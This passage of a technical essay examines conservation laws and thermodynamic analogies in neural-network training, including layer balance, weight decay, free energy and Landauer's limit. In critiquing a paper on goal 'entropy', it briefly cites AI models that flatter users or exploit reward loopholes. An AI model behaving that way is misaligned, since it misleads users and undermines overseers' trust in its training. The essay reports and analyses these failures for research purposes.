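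They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with skip connections, on the small images of CIFAR-10, using SGD without momentum or weight decay. They used learning rates $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.005 and trained ten models for 50 steps at each rate. The balance between two consecutive convolutional layers drifted in proportion to $\eta^2$, consistent with the bound. The query–key balance of an attention head did the same in a transformer trained to classify film reviews. Fifty steps is a very short run, though, and even at the highest rate in the image experiment the squared learning rates sum to only 0.00125.

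### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter a little at each step, which stops the weights from growing without limit. In continuous time it adds a term to gradient flow:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta) - \lambda(t)\,\theta.$$

Marcotte and colleagues proved that, under a condition the usual losses meet, every function of time and parameters that this equation conserves has the form $H\big(e^{\Lambda(t)}\theta\big)$. Here $H$ is a conservation law of plain gradient flow, and $\Lambda(t)$ is the total decay applied up to time $t$, the integral of $\lambda$.

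The consequence for layer balance takes one line. The balance is quadratic in the weights, so multiplying all of them by $s$ multiplies it by $s^2$. The conserved function is then $e^{2\Lambda(t)}H(\theta(t))$, and since it keeps its starting value,

$$H(\theta(t)) = e^{-2\Lambda(t)}\,H(\theta(0)).$$

The balance decays exponentially to zero at a rate that depends on $\lambda$ but not on the data. The sums of weights that a final softmax layer conserves are linear in the weights, so they decay as $e^{-\Lambda(t)}$, half as fast as the balance.

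The balance shrinks by a fixed proportion per unit time, so it can be constant only at zero, and training can settle only at balanced weights. The penalty favours balanced weights because, among all pairs with the same product $uv$, the sum $u^2 + v^2$ is smallest when the two weights are equal in size. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the two-weight network ends at $u = v = 0.995$ wherever on the positive side it started. Without weight decay, a trained network's balance reflects how its developers initialised it, but enough weight decay erases this effect.

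### Adam

Marcotte and colleagues analysed a simplified version of Adam that uses the full dataset at each step and keeps no running averages. Dividing each gradient by the root of its own square then leaves only its sign:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L(\theta)\big).$$

Under a flow where every weight moves at the same speed, either up or down, two-layer linear networks appear to have no conservation laws, and the same goes for an attention layer. This finding is empirical and was not proved. The exception is the linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, where $\lvert u\rvert - \lvert v\rvert$ stays constant.

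A network with three weights shows where the law goes. Let $f(x) = u(v_1x_1 + v_2x_2)$ with all weights positive, and take the inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-c)$, with $c$ large enough to make the last output negative. The gradients of the output with respect to $(u, v_1, v_2)$ are

$$(v_1,\,u,\,0),\qquad (v_2,\,0,\,u),\qquad (v_1 - cv_2,\,u,\,-cu).$$

The third gradient is the first minus $c$ times the second. The gradients span only two of the three directions, however much data one adds, and the remaining direction is the gradient of the conserved balance. The signs of the three gradients are $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(-1,1,-1)$, which are linearly independent, so no quantity can have a nonzero gradient perpendicular to all of them.

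Unlike this simplified case, real Adam keeps running averages. A function of the weights that stayed constant at every setting of Adam's averaging constants would also stay constant in the simplified case, so the result counts against any general conservation law for Adam. It does not rule out a law that holds only at one setting. Plain momentum, which averages gradients without dividing by their size, is less destructive of conservation laws. Marcotte and colleagues report from earlier work that its laws involve the velocity of the parameters and the time as well as the weights, and that there are generally fewer of them than without momentum.

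| Training rule, from $u = 2$, $v = 0$ | Final $u$ | Final $v$ | Final balance | Function learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2.06 | 0.49 | 4 | $x$ |
| Gradient descent, step 0.1 | 2.04 | 0.49 | 3.94 | $x$ |
| Gradient descent, step 0.6 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.115 | $x$ |
| Gradient flow, weight decay 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0 | $0.99x$ |
| Simplified Adam | 2.41 | 0.41 | 5.66 | $x$ |

The final balance ranges from 0 to 5.66, and the function hardly changes.

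### Predicting the drift in an image network

A broken law can still be useful if its drift follows a formula. In *Neural Mechanics*, their 2020 paper, Kunin and colleagues combined weight decay with a correction for the extra force that finite steps create. Let $B$ be the difference between the squared norms of two neighbouring groups of weights, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients on the two groups. Their result is

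$$B(t) = e^{-2\lambda t}B(0) + \eta\int_0^t e^{-2\lambda(t-s)}\left(\lVert g_1(s)\rVert^2 - \lVert g_2(s)\rVert^2\right)ds.$$

The first term is the exponential decay derived above. The second is the sum of the $\eta^2$ errors from the individual steps, with weight decay gradually shrinking the older ones.

They checked the formulas on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs. Training ran for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images. Over the roughly 39,000 steps, the squared learning rates sum to about 390, some 300,000 times the largest sum in the ResNet-18 test. The predicted curves almost matched the measured ones for all three quantities plotted: sums of weights in the final layer, norms of weights that feed batch normalisation, and differences of norms between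 the fourth and fifth convolutional layers. They count 12,751 combinations of parameters that the theory describes in the version with batch normalisation.

By the formula, a weight decay of $10^{-4}$ would leave about 46% of the starting balance at the end of a run of this length, and a decay of 0.005 would leave too little to measure. The theory still describes these large departures from conservation.

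Anyone who knows $\lambda$ can forecast the sums in the final layer before training begins. The other two formulas require the gradient norms throughout training, so they explain the drift step by step but cannot predict it beforehand. With strong momentum, the sums in the final layer oscillate as they decay, and the theory matched that too.

One of the broken conservation laws becomes a monotone quantity. Batch normalisation cancels the length of the weights that feed it, so the loss gradient $g$ is always perpendicular to those weights. By Pythagoras, each SGD step without weight decay therefore adds exactly $\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2$ to their squared length, which can only grow, whatever the data. This growth doesn't constrain the network's output, because batch normalisation cancels the length.

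### What the starting balance still determines

The starting balance can leave its mark on a network even if training later destroys it.

The clearest effect is on the speed of training. Zhao and colleagues derived the relation between conserved quantities and convergence rate for two example problems, and found in experiments that certain starting values speed up training. They also connected the conserved quantity to the sharpness of the minimum reached. In the two-weight network, a large balance makes the product $uv$ grow quickly, but it also increases the final curvature $\sqrt{c^2+4}$, which lowers the largest stable step size.

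The balance also affects *how* the network learns. Theorists distinguish a *lazy* regime, in which a network stays close to its starting point and fits the data by small adjustments, from a *rich* regime, in which the hidden units change what they respond to, so that the network learns new features. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a small model exactly to show how the balance moves a network between the two. The model is $f(x) = a\,w^\top x$, with one outgoing weight $a$ and a vector $w$ of incoming weights. It computes a linear function with coefficients $\beta = aw$. Under gradient flow at equal learning rates,

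$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = -\left(a^2 I + ww^\top\right)\nabla_\beta L.$$

The $a^2$ term lets $\beta$ move in any direction. The $ww^\top$ term moves it only along the direction it already has. The conserved balance $\delta = a^2 - \lVert w\rVert^2$ determines which term dominates:

- When $\delta$ is large and positive, $\beta$ follows the path of ordinary linear regression, and learning is lazy.
- When $\delta$ is zero, both terms matter and learning is rich from the start.
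- When $\delta$ is large and negative, $\beta$ first grows or shrinks along its starting direction and turns only slowly, so the rich phase comes late.

When several solutions fit the data perfectly, $\delta$ also influences which one training reaches. *Get rich quick* proves that gradient flow reaches the perfect fit that minimises an explicit function of $\beta$, $\delta$ and the starting point. For negative $\delta$, minimising this function favours solutions that keep the starting direction. The previous section described two networks that began as the same function and learned different functions from the same example, and the formula gives their exact endpoints. The network that ended with the larger weight on $x_2$ had $\delta = -0.96$, and the other had $\delta = 3.99$.

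Nonlinear networks respond differently. Each hidden unit of a ReLU network is active on one half of the input space, and its incoming weights determine which half. If the outgoing weights start out larger, the incoming weights turn quickly, so the active regions change a lot while the parameters move little. If the incoming weights start out larger, the regions stay fixed and training only reweights them. In a test with 100 inputs, where a smaller network generated the targets, the lowest test error came from a small overall scale with larger outgoing weights.

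The same paper applies the idea to more realistic networks by altering the initial scale of some layers. In a one-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic, shrinking the initial embedding, which holds under 6% of the parameters, greatly shortened the time to *grokking*, a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after the network has memorised the training set. Changing the initial scale also affected how many examples a network needed on a synthetic task, and how closely an image network's first filters resembled edge detectors after training. These results show that the initial scale affects learning, but not that the balance stayed constant during training, and the paper acknowledges that its theory omits the effects of finite steps and sampling. In practice, the starting balance is another training setting that developers can tune, like the learning rate.

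### Solutions that training cannot reach

In a two-layer ReLU network with a single output, a unit whose outgoing weight starts larger in magnitude than its incoming weight vector keeps that outgoing weight's sign under gradient flow. The starting balance can therefore make part of the solution space unreachable. In *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024) worked out how this affects the space that training can explore.

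Suppose a network has more than one input and $m$ of these sign-locked units, which the paper calls pathological. The parameter settings with the same balance then form $2^m$ disconnected pieces, one for each pattern of signs, and gradient flow cannot cross between them. Many of these pieces are equivalent, since swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged. With two locked units, for example, the patterns $(+,-)$ and $(-,+)$ are equivalent, leaving three distinct pieces out of four. In general, $m + 1$ distinct pieces remain. Networks with at least two inputs and at least two outputs have only one connected piece.

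Nurisso and colleagues showed this effect with a two-unit network learning $-(x_1 + x_2)$ from 8,000 points in the unit square. The targets are negative, so at least one outgoing weight must be negative. When they made both outgoing weights positive and locked both units, training stalled at a poor fit. When they changed the balance of one unit so that its outgoing weight could change sign, the network learned the function. The balance varied by less than 1% under ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, so these runs came close to gradient flow.

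They also trained networks with two to nine hidden units to classify a standard breast cancer dataset, using 100 random starts for each configuration. Test loss fell as the number of free units rose, and it depended on that number rather than on their share of the total.

Somewhat like Carnot's bound, an obstruction of this kind excludes outcomes without reference to the details of training, but only for a particular starting point. With the two most common random initialisation schemes, locked units become vanishingly rare in networks with many inputs and hidden units. Nurisso and colleagues add that larger steps, Adam and penalties on the weights all break the constraint, so a developer who wanted to keep it as a safeguard would have to give up the standard ways of training.

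### An invariant that holds for many optimisers

The most promising candidate for a law that holds under real optimisers comes from a different symmetry. Exchanging two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. This symmetry is discrete, so it gives no conserved quantity of the kind discussed so far. Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, found that it still constrains training in a way that depends only weakly on the optimiser.

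They treat each hidden unit as a point in space whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights, so a layer is a cloud of points that moves at every step. Their theorem needs two properties of the update rule:

- *Equivariance*: relabelling the units and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step and then relabelling.
- *Continuity*: if two clouds differ by a distance $d$, their updates, before multiplication by the step size, differ by at most $Kd$ for some constant $K$.

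The argument is short. Take two units a distance $d$ apart and swap them. The swapped cloud differs from the original by $\sqrt{2}\,d$. By equivariance the updates are swapped copies too, so they differ by $\sqrt{2}$ times the gap between the two units' own updates. Continuity then limits that gap to $Kd$. After a step of size $\eta$, the new distance $d'$ between the units satisfies

$$(1 - \eta K)\,d \;\le\; d' \;\le\; (1+\eta K)\,d.$$

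The upper limit means two identical units stay identical at any learning rate. The lower limit means distinct units cannot merge when $\eta$ is below the critical value $1/K$. In that regime, Yang and colleagues prove that each step is a *homeomorphism*, a continuous deformation that can be undone continuously. It can stretch or bend the cloud but cannot tear it or glue parts together. Above the critical value, units may merge but still cannot split.

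The result holds for any architecture and loss with interchangeable units, including fully connected, convolutional and attention layers. The update may include weight decay, and Yang and colleagues list SGD and Adam among the rules the result covers. The simplified Adam above fails the continuity condition because its step jumps when a gradient changes sign, so no finite $K$ exists. The statement about identical units needs only equivariance, so it still applies to this version of Adam.

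For a real layer, the theorem constrains only the number of distinct hidden units. The layer has finitely many units, and the only topological property of a finite set of points is how many distinct points it has. Shapes such as the circles and tori that Yang and colleagues use as illustrations arise only for infinite collections of units. Below the critical learning rate, the number of distinct units is conserved, and above it the number can only fall. Random initialisation makes all the units different, so the number starts at its maximum, the width of the layer, and the constraint rules out nothing that the architecture could otherwise do.

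Units that stay distinct can also become nearly identical. At $\eta K = 0.5$ the inequality allows the distance between two units to halve at every step, which would bring them a million times closer in 20 steps. The theorem would still hold, but the network would behave almost as if it had one unit fewer.

The critical learning rate is also lower than the rates in common use. For gradient descent, $K$ is the steepest curvature of the loss. In the experiments on the edge of stability, that curvature climbed to about $2/\eta$, twice the $1/\eta$ at which merging becomes possible. Yang and colleagues divide training into an early phase that preserves topology and a later one in which units can merge and simplify the network. Each merger removes one unit's worth of parameters and reduces the range of functions the layer can represent. Training cannot reverse this loss, which occurs whether or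 not the lost functions were harmful.

### The four tests

Layer balance can now face the four tests.

Layer balance is not conserved in practical training. SGD preserves it approximately when the steps are small and few, weight decay drives it to zero on a known schedule, and Adam appears to have no such law. The number of distinct hidden units is a more reliable constraint, although at ordinary learning rates it is monotone instead of conserved.

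(b) *Computable without understanding the network.* Layer balance passes, as its derivation showed.

(c) *Every network of its class.* Layer balance passes this test under gradient flow. But its conserved value depends on the initialisation, so a guarantee that relied on that value would also need evidence about the initialisation.

(d) *A bound on something the network does.* Layer balance fails this test, apart from the sign constraint on networks with one output, because rescaling the units changes the balance without changing the function. A developer could use rescaling to make the balance law pass test (a), by returning every unit to its starting balance after each Adam step. The law would then hold exactly in practice, but a harmful network could satisfy it as easily as a harmless one.

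## Free energy and entropy in training

Layer balance resembles the conservation of energy in thermodynamics, and several research groups have also looked for a counterpart to entropy in training. They usually start from the observation that, when SGD runs at a fixed learning rate, the loss falls for a while and then levels off above its minimum. A larger learning rate makes it level off higher.

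Physical systems can stop short of their lowest energy in a similar way. A little water in a warm, sealed room evaporates, although its molecules have less energy as a liquid, because vapour has far more entropy. When a system has a fixed volume and temperature $T$, the quantity that falls is the *free energy*

$$F = U - TS,$$

where $U$ is the energy and $S$ the entropy. The higher the temperature, the more energy the system gives up for each unit of entropy it gains.

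### A second law for idealised noise

Add random kicks to gradient flow, equally strong in every direction:

$$d\theta = -\nabla L\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dW,$$

where $W$ is a random walk and $T$ sets the strength of the kicks. The loss of a single run can now go up or down. But take a large population of runs and let $p(\theta)$ be the density of their parameters. The population has an average loss $U = \mathbb{E}[L]$ and an entropy $S = -\mathbb{E}[\log p]$, which is larger when the runs are more spread out. A standard calculation gives

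$$\frac{dF}{dt} = -\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla(L + T\log p)\rVert^2 \le 0.$$

The free energy of the population therefore decreases monotonically, whatever the loss and the dataset. It stops falling when $p$ is proportional to $e^{-L/T}$, the Gibbs distribution. Entropy alone can rise or fall. For example, it falls if the runs start far apart and training gathers them into one valley.

In a valley $L = \tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, the Gibbs distribution is Gaussian with variance $T/a$. A steeper valley therefore keeps runs closer to the minimum in $\theta$, but the average loss is $T/2$ for any $a > 0$.

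The noise in real SGD comes from sampling the data. Huang and Deng point out that this noise is generally stronger in some directions than in others and changes as the parameters move, so the calculation above does not apply. Experiments are needed to determine whether a free energy describes real networks.

### Measuring free energy in image classifiers

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) hypothesised in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises $F = U - TS$, with a temperature that rises with the learning rate. They tested this on a four-layer convolutional network and ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With normalisation layers, the length of the weights does not affect the network's output, but it affects how far each step turns them, so they rescaled the weights to length one after every step. They tried 28 learning rates from 0.00001 to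 1 and trained the four-layer network for 1.6 million steps per run.

The loss $U$ is easy to measure, but measuring the entropy $S$ properly would take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of weights. Sadrtdinov and colleagues instead took windows of 1,000 points along the training path, connected each point to its 50 nearest neighbours, and estimated the entropy from the total length of the connections. The estimate leaves out an unknown constant, and they assume only that the estimate rises and falls with the true entropy.

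They then worked out the temperature from the other two. For each learning rate, they looked for a $T$ at which its own loss and entropy give a lower $F$ than those of any other learning rate. Suppose three learning rates give these values:

| Learning rate | $U$ | $S$ | $F$ at $T = 0.05$ | $F$ at $T = 0.15$ | $F$ at $T = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0 | **0.10** | 0.10 | 0.10 |
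| Middle | 0.2 | 1 | 0.15 | **0.05** | −0.10 |
| High | 0.4 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | **−0.20** |

Each learning rate has the lowest free energy at some temperature, and these temperatures rise with the learning rate. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since the method picks $T$ to put the minimum in the right place. The hypothesis can still fail, because it requires the loss to rise more and more steeply as the entropy grows. If the middle loss were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the middle rate would have lower free energy than the low rate only for $T$ above 0.2, and lower than the high rate only for $T$ below 0.1, so no temperature would work.

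In networks too small to fit every training image, the temperature rose with the learning rate. For the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it rose smoothly over learning rates from 0.00018 to 0.01. Sadrtdinov and colleagues excluded lower rates, at which the loss had not levelled off by the end of the run, and higher rates, at which the weights wandered almost at random over the whole sphere.

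The fit fails for networks large enough to match all the training data. In the large convolutional network, it held only for learning rates between 0.001 and about 0.005. At lower rates, the loss and entropy both kept falling as the network approached a perfect match to the training data, and the computed temperature fell towards zero.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling noise. At a perfect fit, every example's gradient is zero, so the noise vanishes as training approaches that fit. A small network cannot fit all the examples at once, so their gradients keep pointing in different directions and the noise persists. The paper illustrates this with great circles on a sphere, each marking the points that fit one example. Two circles always cross, so some point fits both examples, but three generally have no point in common.

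This explanation implies that near a perfect fit, the ratio of the average gradient's size to the scatter of the individual gradients should settle at a constant above zero, but in the large network the ratio kept dropping. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that the network was not large enough relative to its data, and the results moved towards the prediction when they trained on fewer images.

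They varied only the learning rate and used plain SGD, without momentum or Adam. The result is also weaker than a second law, because they compared the free energy of final states across learning rates and did not show that it falls during training. In a follow-up, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) extended the framework to SGD with weight decay. They matched the training settings to temperature, pressure and volume, found behaviour close to that of an ideal gas in a simplified model, and report that trained networks follow its main predictions for entropy.

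### Heat in language-model training

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, carried the analogy over to language models. They start from earlier evidence that the loss landscape of these models looks like a river at the bottom of a steep valley. Training bounces quickly between the valley walls and drifts slowly downstream. Their simplified landscape has one coordinate for each motion:

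$$\ell(x,y) = c(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}a(y)\,x^2.$$

Here $y$ is the position along the river, $c(y)$ is the height of the riverbed and $a(y)$ is the steepness of the walls. With gradient noise of size $\sigma_g$, the bouncing in $x$ settles into a bell curve and adds an average of about

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\eta\,\sigma_g^2$$

to the loss. Liu and colleagues call this the *thermal loss*. It does not depend on the steepness $a$, just as in the idealised valley above, and it is proportional to the learning rate, so they read the learning rate as a temperature. For the simplified, sign-only Adam of the previous section, the thermal loss is also proportional to $\eta$.

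They tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained with Adam for 10,000 steps. The learning rate stayed at 0.0006 for most of the run and then fell over the last 1,000 steps to a final value $\eta_{\min}$, which they varied. For the larger final values, the loss on unseen text followed the line $3.145 + 110\,\eta_{\min}$. They estimated from the slope that about 5 million directions, 4% of the total, behave like valley walls.

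The linear trend did not hold at small final learning rates. The loss was lowest at a rate of about 0.00005 and rose below that. Liu and colleagues explain that the learning rate is also the step size, so if it drops too quickly, training has no time to settle into the narrower bell curve.

In the training counterpart of the second law of thermodynamics, if the learning rate drops suddenly from $\eta_A$ to $\eta_B$, the thermal loss decays exponentially towards its equilibrium value at $\eta_B$ and never goes below it, just as a hot object cannot cool below the temperature of its surroundings. This result is useful for designing learning-rate schedules. In the simplified model, the best schedule halves the rate at once and then lowers it roughly in inverse proportion to time.

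The bouncing also affects the slow motion. The average slope that $y$ experiences is the slope of

$$c(y) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\eta\,\sigma_g^2 \ln a(y),$$

and the second term is exactly $-TS$ for a bell curve with $T = \tfrac{1}{2}\eta\sigma_g^2$, up to a constant. So the river coordinate moves down a free energy, and the noise pushes it towards wider valleys. Liu and colleagues call this an entropic force.

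The thermal loss is a small part of the total. At a learning rate of 0.0006, it is 0.066 out of 3.21 on the fitted line. What the model has learned shows up mainly in the height of the riverbed, $c(y)$, which the thermal laws don't specify.

### The arrow of time in training

*Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a sense in which finite steps make training irreversible even without noise.

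They begin with a question from numerical analysis: which smooth flow passes through the points that gradient descent visits? Following gradient flow for a time $\eta$ from $\theta$ leads to

$$\theta - \eta\nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 H\nabla L + \dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A gradient step leads to $\theta - \eta\nabla L$. To remove the discrepancy, we can add $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta H\nabla L$ to the gradient that the flow follows. This extra term is itself the gradient of $\tfrac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, so gradient descent on $L$ behaves, to leading order, like gradient flow on

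$$L_{\text{eff}} = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2.$$

For the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$ with $\eta\lambda = 0.1$, a gradient step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9. Gradient flow for time $\eta$ multiplies it by 0.9048 on $L$ and by 0.9003 on $L_{\text{eff}}$.

The formula for $L_{\text{eff}}$ was known before. Ziyin and colleagues add that three ideas from physics lead to the same quantity, so that four definitions of irreversibility agree to leading order in the step size:

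- *Discretisation error* is the correction just derived.
- *Time renormalisation* replaces each step with two half-size steps that land in the same place, and repeats this indefinitely. The corrections needed are $\tfrac{\eta}{8}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, then half of that, then a quarter, and they add up to $\tfrac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$.
- *Time-reversal asymmetry* is the miss after one step forward and one step back, using the gradient at the new point for the return. In the example above, the return trip ends at $0.99\,\theta$ instead of $\theta$.
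- *Entropy production* compares the probability of a training path with the probability of the same path in reverse, and takes the logarithm of the ratio.

Under the last definition, the entropy production of SGD on a finite dataset is usually infinite. SGD can reach only finitely many points in one step, and the point it just came from is usually not among them, so the reverse path has probability zero. Ziyin and colleagues add artificial noise of variance $\sigma^2$, which makes the entropy production about $2\eta^2\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2/\sigma^2$ per step. They multiply by $\sigma^2$ before letting the noise vanish, so the result stays finite and is proportional to the same squared gradient.

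Because $L_{\text{eff}}$ contains this term, training is biased towards paths with low entropy production, which the paper stresses is different from a bias towards low-entropy states. It is only a bias because the loss also influences which path training takes.

For example, the two-weight network $f(x) = uvx$ has squared gradient $(uv-1)^2(u^2+v^2)$, so the extra term, like weight decay, favours weights of equal size. This term accounts for the drift in layer balance that finite steps cause. If the targets are noisy, the average squared gradient stays above zero even on the curve $uv = 1$, so SGD keeps moving the weights along the curve towards $u = v = 1$ without changing the function.

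Ziyin and colleagues show more generally that the extra term breaks most continuous symmetries that change the scale of weights, but preserves rotations and exchanges of hidden units. This explains why training with finite steps leads to a particular scale among equivalent networks.

In a numerical test, the definitions agreed at small learning rates but diverged at larger ones. All four measures still kept rising. The theory breaks down at the edge of stability, where $\eta\lambda$ is about 2. A gradient step there multiplies $\theta$ by $-1$, but gradient flow on $L_{\text{eff}}$ would multiply it by 0.018.

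### Why the learning rate is a poor temperature

A higher temperature makes the molecules of a gas move more. Ziyin and colleagues tested whether a higher learning rate does the same to a small transformer with two layers, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 64 symbols. They trained it to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, and replaced 5% of the target symbols at random so that the noise would never disappear. After 1,000 steps with Adam, they raised or lowered the learning rate by a factor of five and continued training.

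The temperature picture predicts that a higher learning rate makes updates fluctuate more. This happened in a linear model, but in a transformer the updates fluctuated less. Ziyin and colleagues explain that a linear model has only one minimum, so larger steps make it fluctuate more around that minimum. A transformer has many minima and flat directions, and the larger penalty on squared gradients moves it to a region where the updates fluctuate less.

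They warn that calling $\eta$ a temperature can be misleading for this reason, and also because $\eta$ scales both the systematic and random parts of each step, while a physical temperature affects only the random part. Sadrtdinov and colleagues avoid some of this trouble by computing a temperature from loss and entropy instead of equating it with the learning rate. The weights of their networks did spread out more at higher learning rates, but they measured this under plain SGD after very long runs. The transformer result concerns the size of updates under Adam in a short run, so both results can be true.

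The transformer experiment is also weaker support for the theory than it seems. The theorems assume that the update is the gradient of some function. Adam generally breaks this condition, and Ziyin and colleagues claim that the theorems cover Adam only when its update meets the condition, possibly after the optimiser's state is described differently. The experiment shows that the naive temperature picture fails, but not whether their mechanism explains the failure.

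### A proposed second law for goals

These results concern weights and losses. Fadli (2025) makes a bolder proposal in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, applying entropy to a model's goals. The paper claims that without correction, an AI system drifts from its intended goals as inevitably as a gas spreads through a room.

The paper assumes a list of possible goals $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and a probability $p(g_i;\theta)$ that the model with parameters $\theta$ pursues each one. Its *ethical entropy* is

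$$S(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(g_i;\theta)\ln p(g_i;\theta).$$

This is zero when the model pursues a single goal and largest when all goals are equally likely. The theorem states that under SGD without corrective feedback, $S$ never decreases. To counteract the increase, developers would need to supply "alignment work" at a rate above

$$\gamma_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{2}\ln N,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how sensitive the model is to changes in them. For 7 billion parameters and $\lambda_{\max} = 1.2$, the threshold is 13.6.

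The definition has a serious problem because entropy measures only how undecided a model is between goals. A model that is completely certain of a harmful goal therefore has an ethical entropy of zero. Fadli concedes that zero means alignment only if the goal is the intended one, but treats low entropy as alignment in the rest of the argument.

The proof has a gap as well. It applies the chain rule to $S$ along the path of SGD, which gives one term from the gradient of the loss and another from the noise. The first can have either sign, since a loss that rewards the intended goal will concentrate the probabilities on it. Fadli says that the second is always positive on average, and leaves the full derivation to a supplement. A model with one parameter and two goals contradicts this. Let the probability of the intended goal be $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and start at $\theta = 0$, where both goals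 are equally likely and $S = 0.69$. Let noise alone move $\theta$ in a random walk. As $\theta$ moves away from zero, the model becomes more certain. Once the typical distance is 10, the noise has lowered the average entropy to about 0.13, and half of the runs have settled on the wrong goal.

In *Towards a theory of machine learning*, Vanchurin (2020) had already derived a "second law of learning" with the opposite sign, under which a network's total entropy decreases until it reaches equilibrium. The two papers define entropy differently, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but the direction of such a law evidently depends on the definition used.

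Fadli's evidence is a simulation of "a 7B-parameter model" over 20 trials of 10,000 steps each. The entropy rose from 0.32 to 1.69 ± 1.08 without alignment work and fell to 0.00 with alignment work at 20.4. However, the simulation only solved the paper's own equation for $S$ numerically, without involving a language model. The theory assumes that the entropy production rate in this equation is positive, so entropy was guaranteed to rise without alignment work.

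In the paper's breakdown of the result, entropy rose by 0.80 when noise was the only source and by 0.57 when the exploitation of loopholes in the reward was the only source. Together they raised it by 1.37, exactly the sum. Fadli describes the combination as synergistic, but an equation that adds two rates would produce the same total. The reported test statistic, $-14.2$, also does not fit the reported figures. A difference of 1.69 with a standard deviation of 1.08 over 20 trials gives a value of about 7.

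The assumptions may not describe any real model. Fadli suggests inferring the goal probabilities from behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain an agent's actions. Many different rewards usually explain the same actions, so the probabilities would depend on the method. The theorem also assumes that noise is equally strong in all directions, which is not true of SGD. The threshold depends on the raw number of parameters, so adding a billion unused parameters would increase the alignment work a network supposedly needs without changing its behaviour. Once developers stop updating a model's weights, $\theta$ and $S(\theta)$ are both constant.

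Fadli cites real failures as evidence, such as models that flatter their users or exploit loopholes in a reward, but in these cases training pushed the model firmly towards the wrong behaviour. They do not look like a gradual spread over many goals. Sadrtdinov and colleagues observed something like unconstrained spreading at their highest learning rates, where the weights wandered almost uniformly over the sphere, and the resulting networks classified images at close to chance level. Random drift in the weights destroys abilities, so it is unlikely to produce a competent system with bad aims.

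### The least work that alignment could take

Some AI safety writers make a more modest argument from the same analogy. Very few settings of a network's weights produce a capable model, and fewer still produce one that also behaves well. Training has to find one of these rare settings from a random start, and that takes a minimum amount of work.

In information-theoretic terms, if one in a million of the models that fit the training data also behaves acceptably, choosing such a model takes about 20 bits of information, because $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. Twenty yes-or-no answers could supply those bits if each answer halved the remaining candidates. In practice feedback is much less efficient, and nobody knows the real fraction for any large model.

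The amount of selection that went into a model is also a poor guide to what the model was selected for. Under the bound, selecting a model that behaves badly in some specific way takes as many bits as selecting one that behaves well, if the two kinds of model are equally rare. A network trained to memorise labels from a cryptographic random-number generator may go through as much optimisation as a useful network and learn nothing that applies to new inputs.

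### Landauer's limit

The argument above becomes physical when we attach an energy to each bit, which Rolf Landauer did in 1961. Erasing a bit takes a memory cell that could be in either of two states and forces it into one, so its entropy falls by $k_B\ln 2$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. The second law then requires the surroundings to gain at least as much, and the eraser must release heat of at least

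$$k_B T\ln 2 \approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

at 300 K. Unlike the analogies, this is the second law itself, and every computer is subject to it.

The limit applies only if we count the energy needed to prepare blank memory. Without counting it, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) show in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, a system that always writes to fresh, blank memory can in principle learn a great deal while releasing almost no heat. For a machine that reuses its memory, they derive a ceiling of about $3.5\times10^{20}$ bits learned about its environment per joule of heat, which they describe as far above what hardware achieves.

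D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, worked out the minimum for the smallest possible training run, which fits the slope $\hat w$ of a line through the origin by SGD. After $\tau$ steps with $B$ examples each, the least energy is

$$k_B T\ln 2\,\big(\tau B\,H(X,Y) - H(\hat w)\big),$$

where $H(X,Y)$ is the number of bits of entropy in one stored example and $H(\hat w)$ the number in the final slope. The machine loads data, keeps only the slope and erases everything else, so the number of examples dominates the cost.

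The same accounting gives a rough figure for the GPT-2-small run described earlier, which processed 10,000 batches of 480 text blocks with 1,024 tokens each, or 4.9 billion tokens. A token carries at most 16 bits, so the minimum energy needed to erase all of the data is at most $2.3\times10^{-10}$ joules. The run used eight Nvidia V100 processors, which Nvidia rates at about 300 watts each. Together they would use that much energy in a tenth of a picosecond.

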